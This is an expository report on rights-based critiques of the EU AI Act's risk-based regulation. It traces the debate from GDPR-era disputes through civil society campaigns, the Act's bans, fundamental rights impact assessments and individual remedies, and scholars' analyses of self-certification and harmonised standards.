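# Rights-based critiques of risk-based AI regulation in the EU AI Act

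## Before 2020: Risk and rights in European data protection law

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It takes a risk-based approach, in which legal duties grow stricter as the estimated risk of an activity rises. Digital rights organisations objected to this approach before the European Commission had published a draft. In early 2021, Access Now made the case in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, which was republished by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. They wanted a rights-based approach, which starts from the rights people can enforce and applies them whatever the level of risk. They argue that a company asked to estimate the risk to someone's privacy or equal treatment will treat the right as a matter of degree and aim only to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, and that the company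 often stands to gain from the system it is assessing. Defenders reply that a law which treated all AI systems alike would burden harmless ones needlessly. The legal scholar Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI. Lawyers and regulators had already debated many of the same questions about data protection in the 2010s.

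### The tiers and the definition of risk

The Commission presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels. The top level covers practices that legislators banned because they judged the risk unacceptable. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unjustified bad treatment. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider, meaning the firm that develops a system or markets it under its own name, may sell these in the EU only if they meet detailed requirements. The third level carries transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no obligations under the Act. Legislators did most of this sorting themselves by listing banned practices and high-risk uses in the text.

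The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Product safety engineers use much the same formula for toys and machinery, where the harm is usually an injury. Legislators extended it to harms to fundamental rights, and much of the later dispute is about whether it works for such harms.

### Fundamental rights and the Charter test

In this report, a fundamental right is a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. Its rights include privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and a fair trial. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice can therefore declare an EU law invalid for violating it. These rights apply to companies mostly through legislation that turns them into concrete duties.

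A few of the rights are absolute. Article 4 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and no public interest can justify an exception. But legislators may limit most of the rights at stake in AI regulation, including the right to data protection. Katherine Nolan, a law lecturer in Dublin, notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, expressly treats this right as one to balance against others, in language that comes from the Court's case law.

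Any limit on a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights must meet the test in Article 52(1). It must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, a core that no benefit to society can justify infringing. It must also be necessary for a genuine objective of general interest or to protect the rights of others, so a measure fails if a less intrusive one would work as well. Finally, it must be proportionate, meaning that the intrusion may not outweigh the importance of the aim.

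The Court applied this test in *Digital Rights Ireland* in April 2014. The case concerned an EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The directive provided the required basis in law. The Court found that it left the essence of privacy intact, because companies did not keep the content of messages, and accepted that fighting serious crime was a genuine objective. But it declared the directive invalid because it failed on necessity, which the Court examined as part of proportionality. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and set no adequate limits on the authorities' access to the records.

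Judges who apply this test weigh rights against other things only after the measure has met conditions that involve no weighing. Whoever interferes with the right has to justify doing so.

### The quarrel over the GDPR

The Commission had proposed the GDPR in 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. While the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, worked on the text, support grew for tying the law more closely to risk. Advocates of "big data" argued that regulators should worry less about data collection and more about harmful uses of data. Some also called for lighter rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names, arguing that such data endangers privacy less.

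The national data protection authorities thought this was going too far. On 30 May 2014, their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted a short *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection*. In it, the authorities said that they had always supported a risk-based approach. The old directive already contained one, with stricter rules for sensitive data, for example. But they worried that people were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting it as an alternative to established rights and principles.

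They therefore held that people's rights to see their data, correct it, have it erased or object to its use apply regardless of risk, and must be "just as strong" where the processing is relatively low-risk. The basic principles also apply regardless of risk. Every controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must collect no more than it needs and keep to the purpose it collected the data for. Only the means of compliance may vary with risk, such as impact assessments, security measures and the form of documentation. A village sports club and a hospital must both give a person a copy of her file if she asks for it, but the hospital must do much more to keep the file safe.

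The authorities also wrote that a controller's legitimate interest is not relevant to the risk to individuals. That interest belongs in a separate legal test, which helps to decide whether the controller may process the data at all. They treated risk as broader than damage, and said an assessment should cover every potential adverse effect, from the effect on one person to a loss of trust across society.

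Applying the principles still involves judgments about risk. The authorities themselves called the principles "inherently scalable", because the law often uses words like "adequate" and "necessary". A controller that may keep only necessary data has to decide what is necessary, and its view of the risk will affect that decision.

Six months later, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-linked think tank, published a white paper titled *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014). The Centre agreed that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations" and borrowed the Working Party's phrase about a scalable and proportionate approach to compliance. But it also described risk management as "fundamentally a balancing test". If that is right, an organisation that manages a risk to somebody's privacy is also weighing that privacy against something else, very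 often its own plans.

The legislators largely adopted the authorities' position. Gellert (2017), in *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, reads the final GDPR as following the Working Party and confining the risk-based approach to compliance. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, also obliges controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. According to *The risk-based approach under the new EU data protection regulation* (2019), however, the reform made risk the core model of enforcement and significantly weakened the role of the data protection authorities.

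### Gellert's argument: two ways of managing risk

In *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), Raphaël Gellert, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, found the risk-based and rights-based approaches much more similar than people acknowledged. By then it had become common to call the risk-based approach diametrically opposed to the legal, rights-based nature of data protection.

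He argues that both approaches aim to manage the risks of processing personal data, and that they do so in the same way, with two balancing tests. In both approaches, the second test comes with risk-reducing measures, which lawyers call safeguards.

If a delivery company wanted to track its vans by satellite, a data protection lawyer and a risk manager would follow the same steps in different terms. The lawyer would ask whether the company's aim can justify tracking its drivers at all, and then whether the tracking is proportionate once the device switches off after working hours and the company deletes the records within a week. The risk manager would ask whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and then whether the harms that remain after those two measures are tolerable.

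For Gellert, the two approaches differ in timing. The rights-based approach manages risks "from the outset once and for all". Legislators strike the balance when they write the principles, so a controller may not keep data longer than its purpose requires, even if doing so would harm nobody. The risk-based approach is contextual and tailor-made. In its pure form, it replaces the principles with tools for assessing the benefits and harms of each operation, and the organisation then decides whether to go ahead. Gellert saw benefits and drawbacks in both. A fixed rule is hard to negotiate away, but it can fit badly with practices its drafters never imagined. A tailor-made balance can fit well if the organisation striking it can be trusted.

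Gellert's argument complicates the critics' case, although later writers often list him among the critics. If the rights-based and risk-based approaches both involve balancing, then critics cannot distinguish them by objecting that risk regulation weighs rights against other interests. The Charter test supports him, since assessing proportionality also requires weighing. The critics can still object to who does the weighing, when, and under whose review. A parliament that sets a balance in public, subject to court review, is doing something quite different from a company that sets one in an internal document.

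Even the contrast in timing is a matter of degree. The GDPR lets a controller process data for its own legitimate interests unless the person's rights and interests override them. The controller makes that comparison itself, case by case, so the law of rights already includes some tailor-made balancing. Data protection scholars had not settled the role of balancing either. *On Risk, Balancing, and Data Protection* (Gellert, 2017) answered Bart van der Sloot of Tilburg University on the subject, and his *Ten Questions about Balancing* (van der Sloot, 2017) appeared in the same journal issue.

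Gellert (2015), in *Data protection: a risk regulation?*, distinguished the regulation of risk, in which the law treats data processing as a hazardous activity and restrains it, from regulation through risk, in which risk management becomes the instrument of regulation. He discussed the dangers of this "risk management of everything" and looked instead to the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a serious threat before the evidence for it is complete. He accepted that data protection law deals with risks but objected to using risk management as the way to regulate.

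### What is a "risk to a right"?

The GDPR's drafters combined risk and rights in the phrase "risk to the rights and freedoms" of people, and made it the trigger for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In *A risk to a right?*, van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016) asked what the phrase could mean. Risk combines probability and severity and comes in degrees, whereas a court hearing a rights case gives yes-or-no answers on whether somebody interfered with the right and whether the interference was justified. A risk to a right might be the probability that a violation occurs, or the probability that a person suffers because of one. These probabilities can differ. A hospital clerk who reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity has certainly broken data protection law, but the neighbour may never feel any effect.

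van Dijk and colleagues warned that merging risks and rights in this way could change the meaning of both "into something hardly predictable". They mapped how different practices relate the two ideas, in order to find gaps in the way organisations carry out DPIAs, and they suggested that the method in its existing form might itself endanger the rights to privacy and data protection. They did not want to scrap it. They thought its designers could learn from environmental governance and from the courts, which have their own experience of relating risks to rights.

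In his 2017 text on compliance, Gellert observed that the GDPR tells controllers to act when there is a high risk to rights and freedoms, but then asks them to assess the impact on the protection of personal data, as if these were two separate things. To resolve this, he proposed interpreting the risk as the likelihood that a processing operation will fail to comply with the GDPR, combined with how serious the failure would be. Violations of people's rights are then consequences of non-compliance, which the controller must consider when deciding whether to proceed. On this reading, the principles apply in every situation, as the Working Party wanted, and the assessment still covers rights beyond privacy. But harm from fully lawful processing is hard to account for, because no breach causes it.

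The GDPR uses the word "risk" in numerous provisions without explaining what a risk to a right is or how to assess it, as Böröcz (2016) pointed out in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data*. Almost a decade later, Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, still found no specific definition. They also found that controllers often identified risks imprecisely, left some out and confused the key concepts. Two Belgian airports received fines in 2022 over the quality of their data protection impact assessments. Kloza and colleagues propose a shared, regularly updated database of things that can go wrong, which would help assessors spot problems but would not settle what a risk to a right is.

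The Commission carried the language of risk into its AI proposal of April 2021, and *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation* (Gellert, 2021) compares the proposal with the GDPR. According to a summary by the journal issue's editor in *Identity and Citizenship in the Algorithmic Society* (Gorgoni, 2021), Gellert found that risk determines how much an organisation must do to comply with the GDPR, whereas in the proposed AI Act it determines whether a system crosses the threshold for regulation. *The European risk-based approaches* (De Gregorio and Dunn, 2022) describes the GDPR as working from the bottom up, with organisations assessing their own risks, and the AI Act as working from the top down, with legislators assigning the risk categories.

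Gorgoni reports that Gellert thought careful interpretation could narrow the gap, since both laws deal with fundamental rights, which are hard to quantify. But Gellert found the Commission's focus on high risk rather friendly to risk-taking, and noted that it could have required every AI system to meet minimum protections for health, safety and fundamental rights. In the data protection authorities' view in 2014, low risk reduced a controller's paperwork but left people's rights unchanged. Under the AI Act, a low-risk system is exempt from nearly all of the Act's duties, and anyone it harms has to seek protection under other laws, including the GDPR.

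## 2020 to 2024: The campaign for a rights-based law and what legislators granted

The European Commission first explained how it would regulate AI by risk in its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of February 2020. High-risk applications would have to meet new requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight, and all others would stay under existing law. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and its particular use there was also risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would therefore not count as high-risk, because a fault in it would rarely do serious harm. The Commission made exceptions for recruitment and for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces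 or other bodily features). Both would be high-risk in any sector.

The Commission proposed no bans. Its own expert group had recommended a risk-based approach in June 2019, but with a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks. Smuha (2025) writes in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Commission ignored the precautionary part.

### Access Now's objections

In February 2021, Access Now made several independent claims in arguing for regulating AI by rights. The boldest was that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". Taken literally, this is wrong for most rights, because the Charter test allows legislators to limit them and Article 16 protects companies' freedom to conduct a business. The claim holds only for absolute rights and for the essence of the others.

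The objection is stronger if it concerns who does the weighing, who benefits, and what people can do when the decision goes against them. In *Attention EU regulators*, written for EDRi in October 2020, Chander and Jakubowska had already concluded that, in practice, assessments must be public and the people affected must be able to contest them.

Access Now also argued that companies would understate risks because they want to bring their products to market. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of rights. Access Now gave no examples of companies understating risks. The Commission did decide against letting each provider judge whether its own system was high-risk, but its reason was that companies would face uncertainty and extra costs in working out whether the law applied to them. Most providers of high-risk systems would still check their own compliance.

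Critics also worried that dangerous systems would be classed as low-risk and escape oversight. Access Now gave the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which many people consider trivial but which systematically misgenders trans people. The Commission made a concession by 2021 and dropped the sector condition, because a courthouse may use AI for harmless document management while others may use it dangerously in a supposedly low-risk sector. A list of specific uses can still miss things, and the Commission's list had to rest partly on judgment because, as it admitted, robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce.

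Access Now argued that no safeguard could make some uses acceptable, including remote biometric identification, automated gender detection and "other forms of behavioural prediction". Even perfect accuracy would not help, because it would make facial recognition better at tracking people. Chander and Jakubowska asked how someone who stays away from a protest because of live facial recognition could quantify the freedom they had lost.

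This claim fits the Charter test better than Access Now's language of non-negotiable rights suggests. A camera network that scans every passer-by to find a few suspects affects many people with no link to any crime. The Court objected to data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland* in large part because it did the same. Such surveillance therefore arguably always fails the necessity condition. The argument does not cover everything on Access Now's list. "Behavioural prediction" could include software that forecasts which customers will cancel a subscription, and it is hard to see why that should always be unlawful.

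### An assessment for every system

Access Now wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI system in the public and private sectors. The developer or the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system in its work, would have to prove that the system did not violate human rights. Independent experts and regulators would carry out the assessment before the system came into use and at regular intervals afterwards. Access Now accepted that risk could help decide what followed from the results, but it objected to using risk to decide which systems to assess.

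Access Now's *Trust and excellence*, its June 2020 response to the White Paper, also called for public registers of AI systems and for several bans. These included bans on indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing, general scoring of citizens, autonomous lethal weapons, and the use of AI as the sole basis for granting essential services such as social security. In early 2021, Access Now and 61 other organisations pressed the Commission to include such red lines in its proposal.

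Chander and Jakubowska reported that 14 member states, led by Denmark and including France and Poland, had instead asked the Commission to make high-risk AI "the exception rather than the rule". Denmark was still making this case a year later in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of governments' comments on the proposal. It asked that obligations follow the level of possible harm without unnecessarily hampering innovation.

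### Why the Commission refused

The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) described a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) called the law proportionate because it would impose regulatory burdens only where systems were likely to pose high risks to rights or safety.

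The full impact assessment shows how the European Commission reached that view. The Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to a law that put every AI system under the same requirements whatever its risk. It assumed that an average system cost €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 to 5 per cent. If every system had to comply, and investment in 2025 reached the highest forecast of about €65 billion, compliance would cost around €3 billion in total. The Commission estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk, so applying the requirements only to them would cost between €100 million and €500 million. Checking compliance would cost another €1 billion to €3 billion if the law covered all systems, and about €100 million if it covered only high-risk ones.

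The Commission conceded that covering every system might protect fundamental rights better. But it thought the burden on companies would interfere with their freedom to conduct a business and could stop low-risk applications that support people's rights, such as tools for detecting bias. It chose strict rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. In the consultation on the White Paper, 42.5 per cent of respondents had supported limiting new requirements to high-risk applications, and 30.6 per cent had expressed doubts about this limit. Among civil society organisations, more opposed the limit than supported it.

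The Commission costed a different option from the one Access Now had proposed, so its figures do not settle their dispute. It priced a full set of product requirements for every system, covering data, documentation, transparency and robustness. Access Now had asked for an impact assessment of every system, with further consequences depending on the result. That could have been cheaper, though bringing in independent experts for every system, including spam filters, would also have been costly.

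The Commission separately considered requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but only for high-risk systems. In a FRIA, a deployer sets out in writing, before first using a high-risk system, how it may affect people's rights. The Commission rejected the requirement as unnecessary, reasoning that deployers would normally already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR, which could be interpreted broadly enough to cover other rights.

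The lawyer Alex Lawrence-Archer disputed this in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (2023), an opinion that the campaign group Avaaz published during the negotiations. He pointed out that the GDPR requires a DPIA only where an organisation processes personal data. Police could use anonymised crime statistics to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, and so send more officers to areas that they already over-policed, without having to carry out a DPIA. He also found that regulators' guidance on DPIAs tended to focus on data security. He accepted that the two assessments overlap, and suggested that deployers carry them out together.

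The proposal was also shaped by the EU's lack of a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The European Commission said it relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that genuinely improve the internal market. It added Article 16, on data protection, for the rules on live biometric identification by police. The GDPR is also based on Article 16, but that article would not support a general law on AI because many AI systems use no personal data. The reliance on Article 114 helps explain why the proposal resembled product safety law. Legislators could still have given people individual rights, since EU consumer law had long done so under the same article.

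### The 2021 joint statement

The proposal banned a few practices but gave no new rights to people affected by AI systems. On 30 November 2021, a coalition responded with *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), drafted by EDRi, Access Now and eight other organisations. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 signatories.

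They called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional", because a system's risk depends partly on where and how it is used, which legislators cannot fully know in advance. Yet most of their demands worked within the Commission's tiers. They wanted a way to add to the list of banned practices, and a longer list of high-risk uses that would include healthcare and insurance. They also dropped Access Now's demand for an assessment of every system. Every deployer of a high-risk system would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and publish the results in an EU database, while deployers of other systems would only be encouraged to make a preliminary assessment.

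Some demands applied whatever the level of risk. The coalition wanted every AI system to be accessible to people with disabilities, and information on its energy use and emissions to be public. It asked for a right to an explanation of any decision taken with the help of a system covered by the Act, and a right not to be subject to systems that broke the Act. It wanted people to be able to go to court over either right, alone or as a group. It also wanted public interest organisations to be able to file complaints, each of which would trigger an investigation.

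The Council and Parliament moved in different directions. In December 2022 the Council narrowed the definition of AI, added an exception for national security and proposed letting providers argue that a listed system was not high-risk. Parliament accepted that last idea in June 2023, but it also wanted mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), remedies for affected people and an unconditional ban on live biometric identification in public. This was a major change from October 2020, when Chander and Jakubowska complained that Parliament's report on AI ethics did not draw "a single red line". Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

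### The bans

| Practice | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Coalition's demand, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification in public places | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Ban on live and later use by anyone, with no exceptions | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions; later use is high-risk |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for companies too | Ban for both, if it leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original context |
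| Predicting crime | High-risk | Ban for police and criminal justice authorities | Ban on predicting a person's offences solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | Mostly a duty to inform people | Ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Duty to inform people | Ban in public places and for sensitive traits | Ban on inferring certain traits, such as race or sexual orientation |
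| Risk-profiling of migrants | High-risk | Ban where it restricts asylum or makes procedures unfair | High-risk |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban covering age and disability | Ban covering any sensitive or protected characteristic | Ban covering age, disability, and social or economic situation |

Legislators also banned the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage to build recognition databases, which the Commission had not proposed in 2021. The Commission had also rejected bans on predictive policing and on AI in migration control, arguing that the high-risk requirements would make such systems accurate, transparent and non-discriminatory enough. By 2024 legislators had partly abandoned that argument for policing but kept it for migration.

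The Commission had rejected a complete ban on live facial recognition because police might need it in a few serious cases, such as an imminent terrorist attack. The final Act allows police to use it to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and a court or independent authority must give approval in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and request approval within 24 hours.

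These conditions supply much of what the Court found missing in the data retention directive, including limits on time, place and purpose. But the cameras still scan the face of everyone who walks past. Smuha adds that governments may install the equipment for the exceptional cases, which makes it easier to expand its use later. The ban does not apply to a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, which is subject to the GDPR instead.

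### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the Act introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that the Commission had thought unnecessary, but required it of fewer organisations than the coalition wanted. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry one out before they first use most of the high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. Any deployer must also do so if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system does not need a FRIA, although a public hospital using the same software does.

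The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results on a standard form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Where a DPIA already meets some of these requirements, the FRIA complements it, much as Lawrence-Archer had suggested.

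Parliament's version, which Lawrence-Archer summarised, went considerably further. It covered every deployer of a high-risk system and required a detailed plan for reducing harm. Deployers that could not reduce the risks could not use the system. It also required most deployers to consult, as far as possible, representatives of the people affected, and required public authorities and the largest online platforms to publish a summary.

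The final Article 27 contains neither the duty to consult nor the rule against deployment. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. Access Now had wanted a test that a system could fail. Under Article 27, a deployer could record a serious risk to people's rights, describe what it would do if the harm occurred, and deploy the system without breaching the article, though it might still break other laws.

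The public sees little of the fundamental rights impact assessments. Public authorities must include a summary of theirs when they register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, but police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public. Private deployers generally do not have to register.

### Complaints and explanations

Legislators did add two rights for individuals. Article 85 lets any person or organisation, including the public interest groups the coalition had in mind, complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate each one.

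Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, again excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected loan applicant could ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

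Legislators did not grant the right the coalition had sought to be free from systems that violate the Act, or a general right to take such violations to court. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) published *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* on 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave the Act its final approval. Leufer worked for Access Now, and Hidvegi had led its work on AI and sat on the Commission's expert group. They argue that the Act moved away from the GDPR's rights-based model, that this weakened the Act's protection of human rights, and that other countries are likely to copy the approach.

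The GDPR and the AI Act differ most clearly in what people can do when they are harmed. The GDPR lets them sue an organisation for violating their data protection rights and claim compensation, while the AI Act lets them complain to an authority and, in some cases, ask for an explanation. The Act leaves people's GDPR rights in place where AI systems process personal data. But residents of a neighbourhood that police patrol more heavily because of anonymised statistics cannot rely on the GDPR, and the AI Act gives them no claim of their own against the police.

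## 2022 to 2025: Scholars test the risk model, and its defenders reply

Campaigners had objected to gaps in the AI Act, and legal scholars asked whether such gaps come with regulating by risk. Margot Kaminski predicted several of them in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), while the Act was still a draft. She argues that legislators who adopt risk regulation also take on its "policy baggage", habits and weaknesses already familiar from environmental, health and safety law.

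### What risk regulation costs

Legislators who regulate by risk usually assume that people will use the technology, and try to make it safe enough. If a city's software wrongly accuses parents of neglect, these legislators ask for better training data and may never ask whether the city should score parents at all. Kaminski doesn't think all risk regulation works this way. In the United States, for example, nobody may sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor until a regulator has approved it. The tendency is stronger in laws with few bans and no licensing. The AI Act has no general licensing, and its bans are narrow.

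Regulators can also measure a toxic chemical in a river more easily than harm to dignity or autonomy, which has no comparable unit, and they tend to leave harms they cannot quantify out of the analysis. Kaminski mentions the American nuclear regulator, which declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Adding up harm across a population can also hide who suffers it, and a large benefit to the public may outweigh a grave injury to one person.

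A political decision can also look technical when it is expressed as a number. To limit cancer-causing chemicals in food, American regulators had to infer the danger to people from animal studies, and they settled on a factor of one hundred. Kaminski regards this as a policy decision because the regulators chose the number by judgment.

De Gregorio and Dunn had taken a more favourable view of such decisions in 2022. They see risk as a way of balancing constitutional values. Legislators look for the best combination of protection for rights and freedom for business, and De Gregorio and Dunn consider such balancing typical of European constitutional law. On their account, weighing rights against innovation is the purpose of risk regulation rather than a hidden defect. This is a good answer for the tiers, because Parliament and the governments fought over the bans and the high-risk list for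 three years. It is a weaker answer for the decisions they left to others. Kaminski had complained in particular that the draft left contested policy questions to private standards bodies.

Her last objection is that risk regulation aims to prevent harm and rarely compensates the people who are injured when prevention fails. Regulators also learn from lawsuits what they have missed, so they may be slower to update a law that gives nobody a reason to sue.

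Kaminski asks what legislators gain and lose by choosing risk regulation. She would keep it, but she wants them to deal with its known faults and to consider adding individual rights and liability. She does not conclude that rights can never be weighed against anything else.

### Four models under one name

Kaminski also found that people use "risk regulation" to mean at least four different things. American federal agencies developed a quantitative model between the 1960s and the 1980s, in which officials measure a harm and compare it with the cost of preventing it. Another model, found in American environmental law, relies on democratic oversight. A project's backers must publish an assessment of its effects before it starts so that the public can debate them, but they may still go ahead after disclosing that the project is harmful.

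A British model, dating from the Hampton Report of 2005, helps regulators allocate their effort. They score firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and send inspectors where the scores are highest. Under another model, enterprise risk management, companies continually look for and reduce their own risks, sometimes with guidance from a public body. Kaminski saw the draft AI Act as a descendant of the British model, combined with product safety law.

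These models can conflict. For example, a company that has to publish whatever it finds may look less hard for problems. Kaminski suspects that many disputes over AI law arise because people want different models without saying so. The 2021 coalition wanted deployers to publish their impact assessments, much as American environmental law requires, but legislators let companies keep most of their risk analysis private unless the authorities request it.

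### AI systems as products

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, finished in 2026, Kaminski and Selbst apply this analysis to the adopted text. They object that legislators treated AI systems like lifts or children's toys, although many are part of how a bureaucracy makes decisions. Product safety authorities can order a recall once they find a danger, which makes sense only if society can tolerate some harm in the meantime. EU fundamental rights law is usually concerned with whether somebody violated a right, not with how much measurable harm followed.

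They also set out an argument for the product approach, which is that the AI Act does not have to do everything because people can already rely on the Charter, the GDPR and other laws to protect their rights. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and in February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have brought national rules on liability for AI closer together. Much will also depend on who enforces the Act. Finland planned to rely on its transport and communications agency, while Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities, which have more experience with rights.

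Kaminski and Selbst see the product approach as a break from what one would expect of the EU. The legal scholars Mei and Sag reject that expectation because, in their view, EU AI law was never driven by rights. If they are right, the Act cannot have moved away from a rights-based model, as Leufer and Hidvegi had argued it did. The Act's first article gives Mei and Sag some support, because it mentions the internal market and the uptake of AI before fundamental rights. The history of data protection fits their view less well. The Court of Justice struck down the data retention directive, and later two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, for violating fundamental rights.

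### Article 9 and residual risk

Smuha and Karen Yeung, her co-author on the 2025 chapter, examined how the Act would work inside a company. Yeung had been a member of the Commission's expert group on AI, and Smuha had coordinated it.

They concentrate on Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must estimate these risks, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Some risk will remain, and the provider must judge this residual risk acceptable.

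The Act does not say how much risk is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung doubt that providers should decide, because the people who would suffer from a mistake may take a very different view. They also found an ambiguity in Article 9(3), which limits the duty to manage risks to those the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. A provider could read this as allowing it to ignore every other risk or, more in keeping with the Act's stated aims, as forbidding it to sell a system with an unacceptable risk that it cannot reduce.

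De Gregorio and Dunn had read the 2021 proposal differently, and thought it left companies relatively little discretion over safeguards. They were right that the law prescribes many measures, from record-keeping to human oversight. But the provider still decides when those measures are sufficient, and for fundamental rights that is harder than deciding which measures to take.

### Self-certification and the evidence against it

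Providers use a conformity assessment to show that they have met the requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they may do this assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including systems that rank job applicants, help examine asylum claims or decide who receives benefits. An outside body must do it for biometric systems whose providers do not follow published standards, and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The EU's data protection authorities asked for more outside checks during the negotiations but did not get them.

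Public authorities mostly step in afterwards. They can demand documents, order a recall and impose heavy fines. But Smuha and Yeung point out that an authority may evaluate a system only if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. Until then, a false declaration may go unnoticed outside the company.

Smuha and Yeung wrote before the high-risk rules applied, so they took their evidence from physical products. They cite a study by Larson and Jordan of toy recalls over two years, which found that authorities recalled toys 9 to 20 times as often in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, as in the United States, where an independent body has to check them. But the number of recalls depends partly on how hard authorities look for unsafe toys, and the two markets differ in more than their certification rules. Smuha and Yeung also mention earlier studies that found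 higher rates of injury among workers where companies assessed themselves.

Their other example is the PIP breast implant scandal. About 40,000 women in France, and possibly ten times as many worldwide, received implants that the manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade the law required. A reputable German certifier had approved them. EU law had let the manufacturer choose a procedure in which the certifier audited its quality management and did not have to inspect the implants.

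An outside body was involved in this case, so it was not a failure of self-certification. It shows that a certifier may learn little from a company's paperwork, which gives reason to doubt that outside certification would solve the problem for AI. A certifier that read only a provider's documents could easily miss that a hiring system discriminates.

We can't infer from either case how often self-certification will fail for AI. A laboratory can identify the wrong silicone, but showing that a hiring system discriminates unlawfully often takes a legal argument. Bad AI systems may therefore stay on the market longer than bad toys. But high-risk systems must log their operation, which could make some faults easier to trace.

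### Who writes the standards?

Most providers will probably follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, rather than interpret Article 9 on their own. The law then presumes that they comply, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Smuha and Yeung therefore expect these standards, which are voluntary in name, to determine how much protection people get.

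Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, took on the work of drafting the standards. Smuha and Yeung argue that people from large companies tend to dominate standards committees, and that the experts are mostly engineers and computer scientists who know little about how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. Civil society groups may take part, but many lack the money, time and technical experience to have much influence.

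They also doubt that even a well-chosen committee could write standards that protect rights. CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". An inspector can measure the fumes from a factory, but whether a system violates a right depends on the right and the situation. The police might lawfully use face-matching software to find a kidnapped child and unlawfully use the same software to identify people at a demonstration, and an accuracy score would not distinguish the two uses.

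A standard could still be useful without settling such cases. For instance, it could require providers to report error rates separately for men and women, which would give a court better evidence.

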